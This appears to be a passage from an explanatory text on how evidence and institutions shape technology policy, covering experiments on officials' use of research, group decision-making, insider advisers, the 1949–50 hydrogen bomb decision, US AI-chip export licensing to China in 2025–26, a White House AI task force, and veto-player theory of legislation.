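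*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 764 municipal officials in Brazil, mainly elected mayors, using studies of early childhood programmes in Jamaica, Colombia and the United States. Each official received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some of them up to learn what a study had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, under the researchers' assumptions. After seeing a result, officials moved their own estimates roughly a third of the way towards it on average. At that rate, a mayor who had expected a gain of 10 points and saw a study that found 4 would then expect about 8. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all.

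The mayors gave more weight to larger studies, but less than they should have. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as one of the Jamaican ones. If precision depended only on sample size, a Bayesian would have given it 11 times as much weight relative to prior belief, but the mayors gave it only 1.8 times as much. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that mayors gave good news more weight than bad, although their estimates were imprecise. Both teams found that officials underrate precision, so that finding is safer to rely on than the one about good news.

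Officials may also have trouble telling which kinds of study deserve more trust. *All a-board* (2023) summarizes an experiment in which more than 2,000 American education officials preferred large studies from several places and from settings like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational studies. They changed their beliefs more when they received a clear description of how the research worked. An adviser who brings a test result to a committee would therefore do well to explain plainly how many cases the test covers and how the testers chose them.

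### From belief to policy

The second Brazilian experiment tested whether showing mayors evidence changed local policy. At a national convention for mayors in late 2016, the researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local presenter described studies showing that people are more likely to pay their taxes after receiving a reminder letter, and gave the mayors a printed summary. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

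Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from about 32 per cent in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Roughly 334 mayors attended, and at the central estimate about 34 of their municipalities sent reminders because of the session. That would be a large effect for a presentation of less than an hour, though reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and politically harmless. The researchers also acknowledge that telling the mayors to send letters, without mentioning any evidence, might have worked just as well.

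*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether governments use evidence they have produced themselves. Thirty US cities ran 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve their letters and emails. A city might test a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines, for example, and count how many people paid within three months. The researchers later asked every department involved whether it was still using the version it had tested.

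The cities had adopted the new version in only 27 per cent of cases, and whether the trial had shown a benefit made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent of those that appeared to do harm. The size of the effect may have mattered more. Adoption was 17 per cent in the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38 per cent in the third with the largest. Each third had only about 24 trials, so the difference is between roughly 4 adoptions and 9. That could easily be chance, or it could be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

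Adoption depended most on whether the city had been sending a letter or email of that kind before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but kept the message in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial introduced a completely new one. The gap was 55 percentage points, whereas the researchers and practitioners whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked to predict it expected 11. It was just as large within individual cities, and printing costs don't explain it, since emails showed the same pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter every month only has to change the text, whereas a new letter needs someone to take on the job of sending it.

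City employees gave a similar explanation when asked what would help them adopt successful changes. They named having their leaders make the changes a priority as a key factor, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders among the least helpful. The researchers estimated that the cities gained only about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every change that worked.

The Brazilian and American results are more compatible than they first appear. The mayors were learning that a cheap policy worked, while the American departments already knew about their new letters and differed only in how well the letters had worked. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the information had more effect in municipalities already sending taxpayers some message. For a technology company, this suggests adding a new safety test to a release checklist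 that staff already complete instead of creating a separate review. This goes well beyond the evidence, however, because a new safety test could delay a product launch, and rewriting a city's letter about parking fines carries no similar risk.

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 96 US congressional offices and 226 researchers to a matching programme or a comparison group. The programme's staff asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, trained researchers with relevant expertise, and arranged meetings between them. The comparison offices received publicly available research materials. Offices do seem to want such help. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

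In the first six months, 23 per cent more of the matched offices than of the comparison offices introduced bills that referred to research. But a bill could qualify by calling for a new study, so the wording doesn't prove that evidence shaped the policy. Crowley and colleagues also surveyed the offices about three uses of research. Matched offices valued research 7 per cent more for understanding issues, but no more as a direct basis for policy or as support in arguments. The one positive result had a p-value of 0.04, and three independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The programme is promising, but this was its first experimental trial in Congress, and the researchers measured the bills that offices wrote rather than the laws passed.

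Even a government that uses evidence well may adopt a programme that looks weak to researchers. In *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025) studied Japanese schemes that use charitable incentives to encourage exercise. They ran a field experiment with 808 participants, surveyed 2,400 local officials and private-sector employees, and ran an experiment in which policymakers chose between hypothetical programmes. The policymakers cared about other outcomes as well as how many extra steps people would walk, so telling such officials only that a scheme barely increases walking leaves out much of what they want to know.

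### The fact that only one person knows

Important decisions usually go to groups, partly because several people together know more than any one of them, but groups often fail to use this extra knowledge. In a *hidden profile*, the information each member has favors a worse option, and the group can find the better one only by combining what its members know.

Suppose three officials must choose one of two firms, Ash and Birch, to audit an AI developer. Ash has four strengths, and all three officials know about all of them. Birch has six equally important strengths, but each official knows about only two, with no overlap. Each official therefore sees four reasons to choose Ash and two to choose Birch. If they shared everything they knew, Birch would win by six to four.

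Officials don't reliably share everything they know in a discussion. Suppose each official has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. Each of Ash's strengths has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, chance of coming up, because all three officials know it. Each of Birch's has only a 40 per cent chance, because only one official knows it. After the meeting, an official will on average know of 3.6 strengths for Birch (the two they started with and 1.6 of the other four), compared with four for Ash. The officials may leave more confident than before, because they heard colleagues repeat Ash's strengths.

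Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in 1985 with groups of four students choosing a candidate for student president. When everyone had all the information, over four-fifths of the groups chose the best candidate, but no more than about a quarter did when the information was divided among the members as a hidden profile. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 such studies, covering more than 3,000 groups, and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They also discussed far more of the information that everybody shared than of the information only some members had. Most of these groups were strangers working for an hour or so on a made-up problem designed to have a correct answer.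 A real release committee can ask for more time, and its members may never agree on which answer was correct.

One remedy is to tell everyone who knows what. In a 1995 experiment, Stasser and colleagues found that groups solving a murder mystery shared more of their private clues when members knew who was the expert on each suspect. Telling each person privately about their own expertise didn't have the same effect. In the example above, the chair could announce that each official had looked into a different part of Birch's record and ask each to report before anyone gave an opinion.

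Some state legislators use a similar remedy. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), nine Democratic lawmakers from seven states share information and advice about AI bills in a group chat. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who founded it, said lobbyists had been going from state to state and sometimes telling different people different things. A legislator who heard only one account could not tell that it differed from the others.

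But sharing facts doesn't settle every disagreement. Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *Policy by Committee*, analysed more than forty years of meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates. Its members drew different conclusions from the same economic data because they had lasting differences in their beliefs about how the economy works. The committee usually leaned towards the members whose beliefs best fitted recent data, which may be sensible in an ordinary year but could mislead a committee facing something new. Outsiders would see little of this disagreement in the votes. The University of Texas's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) shows that members often preferred different policies but rarely dissented. Similarly, two members of an AI company's release committee could disagree about the same test results because one expects capabilities to rise gradually and the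 other expects sudden jumps, and more testing of the same kind might not bring them closer.

### Advisers on the inside

One way to get evidence to the right person at the right time is to have a knowledgeable adviser there already. Dafoe argues for this in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). He expects chief executives, generals and heads of state to face important decisions about AI that nobody can yet foresee in detail. A paper published today may not address those decisions, but its author will have learned things that help with them. He therefore thinks most of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the papers, such as competent advisers with the credibility and contacts to be heard. Dafoe has since taken this route himself at Google DeepMind.

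A trusted adviser can speed up a decision. The MAUD report, on the feasibility of an atomic bomb, reached Winston Churchill through Lord Cherwell, a physicist who had been his friend since the 1920s. In a short note on 27 August 1941, Cherwell told Churchill that the scientists put the odds of success within two years at ten to one in favour. He said he was less optimistic, but that Britain had to go ahead. Churchill approved the work three days later. An unknown physicist with the same calculations would probably have waited much longer for approval.

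Some of the experiments suggest the same thing, though none randomly assigned advisers to work inside an institution. The Brazilian mayors heard about reminder letters at a convention run by their own association, and Hjort and colleagues warn that the mayors might have treated the findings differently if a think tank or the media had presented them. In the American cities, departments adopted 33 per cent of the tested changes when the employee who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19 per cent when that person had left. The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closest to testing an adviser's role. While working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators on bills that he picked at random for each of them, as he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), he found that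 some of the effect spread to colleagues who shared an office with the legislators he had briefed, which cold emails can't easily achieve.

The usual objection is that people on the inside lose their independence. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described how this happens in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), calling it the "effectiveness trap". Officials who doubt the war keep quiet in one meeting to save their influence for a more important one. Since there is always another meeting, they may never speak up. Thomson also noticed that superiors could tame a dissenter by making dissent his official role. Once everybody expected George Ball, a senior diplomat, to argue against escalation, they could listen politely, feel that they had heard the other side, and carry on.

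The same could easily happen at an AI company. A safety adviser who never objects to a launch has no effect, but one who objects to every launch will soon stop being invited to the meeting. Friedrich's warning about presidents who propose only popular bills applies here too, because outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an adviser is influential or merely agreeable. Institutions also choose their own advisers and rarely choose their harshest critics, which adds to the problem.

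A trusted adviser can also be wrong. In *Science and Government* (1961), the novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow describes how Cherwell advised the British cabinet in 1942 that bombing German cities would destroy a very large share of working-class housing within about 18 months. Two other government scientists checked the figures independently. Henry Tizard thought the estimate was five times too high, and Patrick Blackett thought it was six times too high. According to Snow, a postwar survey found it was ten times too high. Snow admired Tizard and disliked what Cherwell had done, and historians have questioned parts of his account. But it shows the danger of relying on one adviser. Cherwell's friendship with Churchill had helped the bomb project win quick approval, and it also protected his bad estimate from criticism.

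Dafoe's argument still holds despite this objection, but it applies better to a group of advisers than to a single one. Tizard and Blackett could find the mistake because they had seen Cherwell's calculations, but they couldn't correct the policy because neither had his access to Churchill. To get good advice, an institution needs some people close enough to the decision to be heard, and others who can check the same evidence without depending on the decision-maker's favour.

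## How executive branches reach a decision

The executive branch carries out the law. It consists of a president or prime minister and the ministries and agencies beneath them. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, could settle a good deal with one note to Churchill, who trusted him. More often, a head of government hears from several departments that disagree, and some of them later have to carry out a policy they argued against. There are several ways to explain what the executive does, including treating it as one person, as newspapers often do ("Washington has decided"). Each explanation suggests a different place to try to change a decision.

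### Three ways to explain one decision

Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) set out three models of how governments make decisions, and he expanded on them in *Essence of Decision* (1971). His case study was the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade.

In the *rational actor* model, a government acts like one person who compares the options and picks the one that best serves their goals. On this view, President Kennedy's government chose to blockade Cuba because a blockade put pressure on Moscow with less risk of war than an air strike. In the *organisational* model, a government is a loose collection of organisations that follow their own routines. Soviet crews laid out the missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home and did little to hide them, so American spy planes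 could recognise them. A single planner who needed secrecy would hardly have chosen this. In the *bargaining* model, officials with different jobs and interests push for different choices, and the result may be something none of them wanted at the start.

| Model | What it asks | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | What was the government's goal, and why was this the best way to reach it? | When a policy becomes more costly, the government is less likely to choose it | The government keeps the policy anyway, or its departments work against each other |
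| Organisational | Which bodies produced this action, and what were their usual procedures? | What a body does next year will look much like what it does now | A body quickly does something for which it has no procedure |
| Bargaining | Who took part, what did each person want, and what power did they have? | Officials' jobs predict their views, and different participants produce a different result | Officials with the same job disagree sharply, or new participants make no difference |

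The political scientist Stephen Krasner criticized the bargaining model in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). The president appoints most of the people who bargain, decides which of them to listen to and can overrule them all, so Krasner argued that their bargaining mostly reflects the president's own values. He added that blaming "the bureaucracy" lets the president avoid answering to voters for the result.

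Krasner's objection is stronger for issues that a president follows closely than for the details he leaves to others. Presidents appoint officials before they know which questions will come up, so an official chosen for his views on taxes may end up deciding about chips. Presidents also have too little time to check whether officials obey them. In *Presidential Power* (1960), Richard Neustadt recalls Harry Truman predicting that General Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened.

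*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) makes a different criticism, that Allison's predictions don't follow from his assumptions. His rational actor pays too little attention to how rivals will respond. He expects organisations with simple rules to behave simply, but simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour, as computer programs show. His bargaining model includes too many factors, among them rank, skill, deadlines, personality and misunderstanding, so it could explain the Treasury beating the Defense Department in an argument just as easily as the reverse.

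Allison revised the book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, adding newer research and presenting the models as lenses that lead an investigator to ask different questions. This is a reasonable defence of the models as a checklist, but largely concedes that they don't predict much. Specific predictions drawn from them haven't always held up. Edward Rhodes tested one in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994), using the US Navy, whose officers belong to rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors. If careers shape views, an aviator leading the navy should direct more money to aircraft carriers. Rhodes found that the chief's background explained very little about how the navy spent its money.

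### The hydrogen bomb, October 1949 to January 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Lewis Strauss, one of the five heads of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, responded with a memo urging a crash effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Scientists thought such a weapon, then known as the "Super", could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody had a design that worked.

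The AEC put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, which met at the end of October. The panel gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build the weapon, because its only real use was to kill civilians on an enormous scale. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to tie American restraint to a promise from other countries not to build one either.

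On 9 November the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman the commissioners' views. Lilienthal and two colleagues opposed a crash programme, while Strauss and Gordon Dean supported one. Truman then turned to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, a committee that had already advised him that autumn on making more atomic bombs. Lilienthal and Johnson argued so badly at their meeting in December that Acheson afterwards dealt with them separately. In January, Johnson bypassed the committee and sent Truman a paper from the military chiefs in favour of the hydrogen bomb, and Truman said it made a lot of sense.

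The committee met again on 31 January 1950, agreed on a recommendation and walked over to the White House. According to Lilienthal's journal, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When the others said they could, he replied that the United States had no choice. Lilienthal had started to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short. The meeting lasted about seven minutes.

A rational actor account explains the timing well, because the Soviet test had ended the American monopoly and Truman's one question was about what the Soviets could do. But the scientists on Oppenheimer's panel had also reasoned from means to ends, and they concluded that existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super. To use the model to determine which side a rational government would have taken, an analyst would first need to know how that government valued safety, military advantage and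 the lives of foreign civilians.

The organisational model better explains the form of the decision. Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory, had been working on the theory of the Super since the war, and Truman publicly told the AEC to "continue" its work on all kinds of atomic weapons. He also reused an existing committee. In *The H-Bomb Decision* (1961), the political scientist Warner Schilling showed that the January decision committed the government only to finding out whether the bomb would work, and put off the question of producing it in quantity. However, the model suggests that an agency would welcome a big new project in its own field, and most of the AEC's leaders opposed this one.

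Their opposition also counts against the idea that officials' jobs predict their views, since Strauss and Lilienthal sat on the same commission. The bargaining model's emphasis on access fits the case better. Oppenheimer's panel had no seat on the committee of three, whereas Johnson could hand the president a paper himself. In return for his signature, Lilienthal also got a promise to review American strategy as a whole. Acheson's staff wrote most of that review, which became known as NSC 68. It recommended a huge military build-up, the opposite of what Lilienthal had hoped for.

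Krasner could answer that Truman had made up his mind before this bargaining mattered. Days after the meeting, Truman told his staff there had really been no decision to make, according to the diary of his press aide Eben Ayers.

By 31 January there was almost no chance of another outcome. Acheson probably had the last real chance to change it, between mid-November and early January. Johnson was certain to support the bomb and Lilienthal to oppose it, so Acheson had the deciding vote on the committee. He talked to Oppenheimer and to his own adviser George Kennan, who both opposed the bomb, but he couldn't see how American restraint would persuade Stalin to hold back. If he had backed Fermi and Rabi's idea of approaching Moscow first, Truman would have had a two-to-one recommendation for it, supported by a secretary of state he trusted. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), McGeorge Bundy, who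 later advised Kennedy, calls the failure to try this a missed opportunity.

Even so, it might have won only a short delay. The military chiefs and Brien McMahon, the leading senator on atomic matters, would have kept pressing Truman. Also, on 2 February, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. In March, Truman ordered preparations for production. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952.

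### Chips for China

One president took about four months to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. American policy on selling AI chips to China has kept changing for four years, under two presidents, so it gives us more chance to see which parts of the process matter.

The United States can require companies to get a licence before they export a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the licensing rules and issues the licences. Under an executive order from 1995, it consults the State, Defense and Energy departments about applications. If they disagree, a Commerce official chairs the committee that hears the dispute and can decide against the majority. That official's decision stands unless another department appeals it, first to a more senior committee, then to cabinet members and finally to the president.

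In October 2022, under President Biden, BIS restricted chips that were both very fast and very quick at exchanging data with other chips. This stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from freely selling its best products to China. Nvidia responded with versions that exchanged data more slowly but could calculate just as fast. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test and looked mainly at *total processing performance*, which is

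trillions of operations per second × the number of bits in each operation

and generally required a licence for data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more. Nvidia then designed the H20, which can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It scores 296 × 8 = 2,368, safely under the limit. The H200, a more powerful chip that Nvidia sold elsewhere, does about 1,979 trillion and scores 15,832, nearly seven times as much.

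The Trump administration reversed its policy on the H20 within a few months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even this chip needed a licence, and the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. In July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. By August the government wanted 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales in return. Then Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the government.

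Taking a share of the money was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told Congress that Trump had negotiated the share personally with Huang. Teter had warned that Nvidia couldn't lawfully just hand over its profits, according to Meeks's statement in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The administration instead charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. Meeks's account needs some caution because he is a political opponent of Trump and Teter spoke in a closed session.

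In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption that it would refuse such licences with a case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions besides the tariff:

- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
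- Chinese buyers must follow export rules and screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

### Who helped write the conditions

The general conditions left officials to write detailed terms for the licences, and the companies commented on these. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes the House committee's summary of Teter's testimony. According to the summary, Commerce sent Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments. Teter then explained the Chinese companies' position to American officials on a call, at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS. It isn't clear whether Commerce changed anything as a result.

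*He Wants This To Go Fast* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) summarises Semafor's earlier report on a January call about the licence terms. The draft required sellers to know who would use the chips through cloud services, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand. Teter told more than a dozen officials that he had been in a meeting with Trump, who wanted "this to go fast". He called the cloud requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. BIS responded that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies, and that all four departments approve the final version. Even so, officials on the call would have found it hard to check or oppose what the president reportedly wanted.

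Kessler also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This sometimes meant overriding objections from other agencies, Stanciuc writes in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the companies had asked to ship, according to licence records summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Admin Cleared 879,868 Nvidia, AMD AI Chips For China* (2026).

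The records show that BIS limited what it approved. Alibaba, for example, received permission for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. More than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon now links to China's military, but three of them weren't on its list when BIS approved their licences. The checks on smaller buyers look weaker. Cybernews's *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* reports that the *New York Times* visited the listed address of one approved company, New Matrix, and found an empty office.

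Few of the approved chips reached China at first because Beijing could also block them. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China began granting its own import licences case by case in August, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Around 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in the autumn. Persuading BIS to refuse another 100,000 chips in the spring might therefore have made little difference to the number of chips Chinese companies could use that year.

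### An order that nobody carried out

The clearest evidence against treating the government as a single actor is that officials resisted action Trump had approved. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that three times in 2026 (in May, in August and on 5 November), Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. The main target was Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, which denies wrongdoing.

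On 5 November Lutnick met the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and State and the trade representative, who all wanted to act. He seemed to agree, but said he needed to check with the president. Someone suggested going that same day, and the group went to the Oval Office. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported the majority, and then told the group to get it done. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back, but six days later the Commerce Department still hadn't acted.

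Caputo and Curi relied on six unnamed sources, who had an interest in making Lutnick look bad, and Commerce denied part of the account. If the account is broadly right, the bargaining model explains it best. Lutnick had lost the argument but still ran the department that had to write the order, so he could keep the existing policy in place by delaying, and his colleagues had to win the argument again each time. One official also said that Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone to change Trump's mind.

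Krasner would reply that Trump could have set a deadline or dismissed Lutnick, and did neither. A president who approves something three times but tolerates inaction may not want it very much. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an official is disobeying the president or the president is content with the delay.

On 16 November Commerce closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia's computing power from data centres in other countries. The rule covers a mostly legal practice, not the smuggling that the quarrel in the Oval Office was about. The next day Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. On 1 December, after years of denials, Huang told House members that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*.

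Nvidia's own controls seem to fit the organisational model. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said they were probably the controls of a company that made chips for video games, and Meeks said that Huang and Teter each denied being in charge of them (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) quotes both). A company can become central to national security much faster than it rewrites its procedures. In early December 2026, the case-by-case rule for the H200 was still in force, the rental route needed a licence, and Nvidia wasn't using the permission it had worked hard to get.

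### Who is in the room

These cases suggest that who is invited to a meeting can determine its outcome before discussion begins. Suppose five officials rate how freely the United States should sell chips to China, from 0 for no sales to 10 for no limits, and their ratings are 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9. A president who follows the middle rating will choose 4. If the officials at 2 and 3 aren't invited, the middle rating becomes 8, even though none of the officials has changed their view.

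The mix of advisers appears to affect what presidents decide, though presidents don't simply take the middle view. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,685 discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers estimated how willing each adviser generally was to use force. Presidents chose more aggressive policies when hawkish advisers dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own views. This partly answers Krasner, since it suggests that advisers do more than repeat what the president thinks. But presidents don't pick advisers at random for each meeting, and a crisis that calls for force may also bring more hawks into the discussion.

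The most important new executive body for AI is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House accord. Four officials lead it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the agency that regulates financial markets. The other three are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research at the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* adds that Michael was a senior executive at Uber and Kupor a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

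The wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance and the secretaries of Defense and the Treasury. Two outsiders, the venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, also take part, as Hindustan Times reports in *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports. Trump promised that the Force would also deal with consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations, but none of the participants named so far represents any of them.

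This group seems likely to favour security measures and cooperation with companies over licences for AI models, and its charter supports that expectation. The charter treats industry as the main means of managing risk and calls for ways to improve the government's response under existing powers. It also warns against overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton had rejected a pause in developing advanced models four days before his appointment. Trump held the same view and chose the leaders, so recommendations he agrees with won't show whether the membership had any effect of its own. A recommendation he clearly dislikes would be much better evidence.

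The Force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at the same meeting it commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, which will cover cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Sacks co-chairs that group of advisers, so he will help produce the evidence as well as discuss it. According to Stan, the leaders divided the other work, with Michael building a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks, and Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, handling the accord.

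On 5 November the Justice Department created a partner task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A week later the Force discussed national standards for reporting AI incidents. It also considered how banks, power companies and similar businesses could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December, and only Congress can renew it.

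On 3 December the Force and the companies agreed on the deadlines for the accord. The Force has no announced power to punish a company that misses them, although Ferguson's commission has powers of its own. According to Reuters, officials and companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The Force may not last long enough to act on its own advice, because the charter allows Trump's officials to extend it or hand its work to a permanent agency. If they hand it over, which agency they choose could matter more than the wording of the February report. That agency would do the drafting, and the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and Commerce would each bring different staff and habits to the job.

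## How legislatures pass, block and reverse technology laws

The Trump administration could reverse its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within a few months because the president and one department controlled it. Changing a law is usually slower because several bodies must accept the same text, and any of them can stop it. Tsebelis (1995) built a theory of legislation on this point in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defining a *veto player* as a person or group who must agree before the status quo can change.

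Some veto players get their position from a constitution, like the US House, Senate and president. Others are parties in a coalition government. Classifying countries by their number of veto players produces different groups from the usual classifications. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) groups Italy, a parliamentary system with many parties, with the United States because both have many veto players, and contrasts them with Britain and Greece, which have one each.

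### What every player can accept

In a simple model, possible AI laws lie on a line from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict rules). Three veto players have ideal points at 2, 5 and 8, and each accepts any law that is nearer to its ideal point than the status quo is.

If the status quo is 0, the player at 2 accepts any law up to 4, which is as far from 2 as 0 is. The player at 5 accepts any law up to 10, and the player at 8 accepts any law on the line. All three therefore accept any law between 0 and 4, a set that Tsebelis calls the *winset* of the status quo. If the status quo is 3, no law can replace it, because the player at 2 wants looser rules and the other two want stricter ones. No law can replace any other status quo from 2 to 8 either.

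Change gets harder when there are more veto players, when they are further apart and when each is more united internally. But their positions matter more than their number. Adding a fourth player at 4 would make no difference here, while adding one at 1 would narrow the range of policies that could pass from 0–4 to 0–2.

The player who writes the proposal also has an advantage if the others can only accept or reject it. With a status quo of 0, the player at 2 would propose 2, while the player at 8 would propose just under 4. The second law would be almost twice as strict as the first, even though the same players hold vetoes. With a status quo of 3, who writes the proposal makes no difference.

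Tsebelis leaves out cases where a player accepts a worse law in return for something else. Legislators routinely make such trades by putting several measures into one bill. The draft AI bill of June 2026 would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It can also be hard to tell who has a veto. Utah's AI safety bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died after the White House opposed it, as Broadband Breakfast reports. The White House has no vote in Utah, so a list of the state's formal veto players would leave it out.

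### When one vote decides

A chamber or committee is a veto player made up of many people, most of whom seldom decide anything alone. A member of a committee of seven, like a member of Larkfield's release committee, changes the result only if the others split evenly. If the other six vote independently and are each equally likely to vote for or against, the chance of an even split is 31 per cent (20 of the 64 possible combinations of votes). Under the same assumptions, the chance in a chamber the size of the US House, with 434 other members, is just under 4 per cent.

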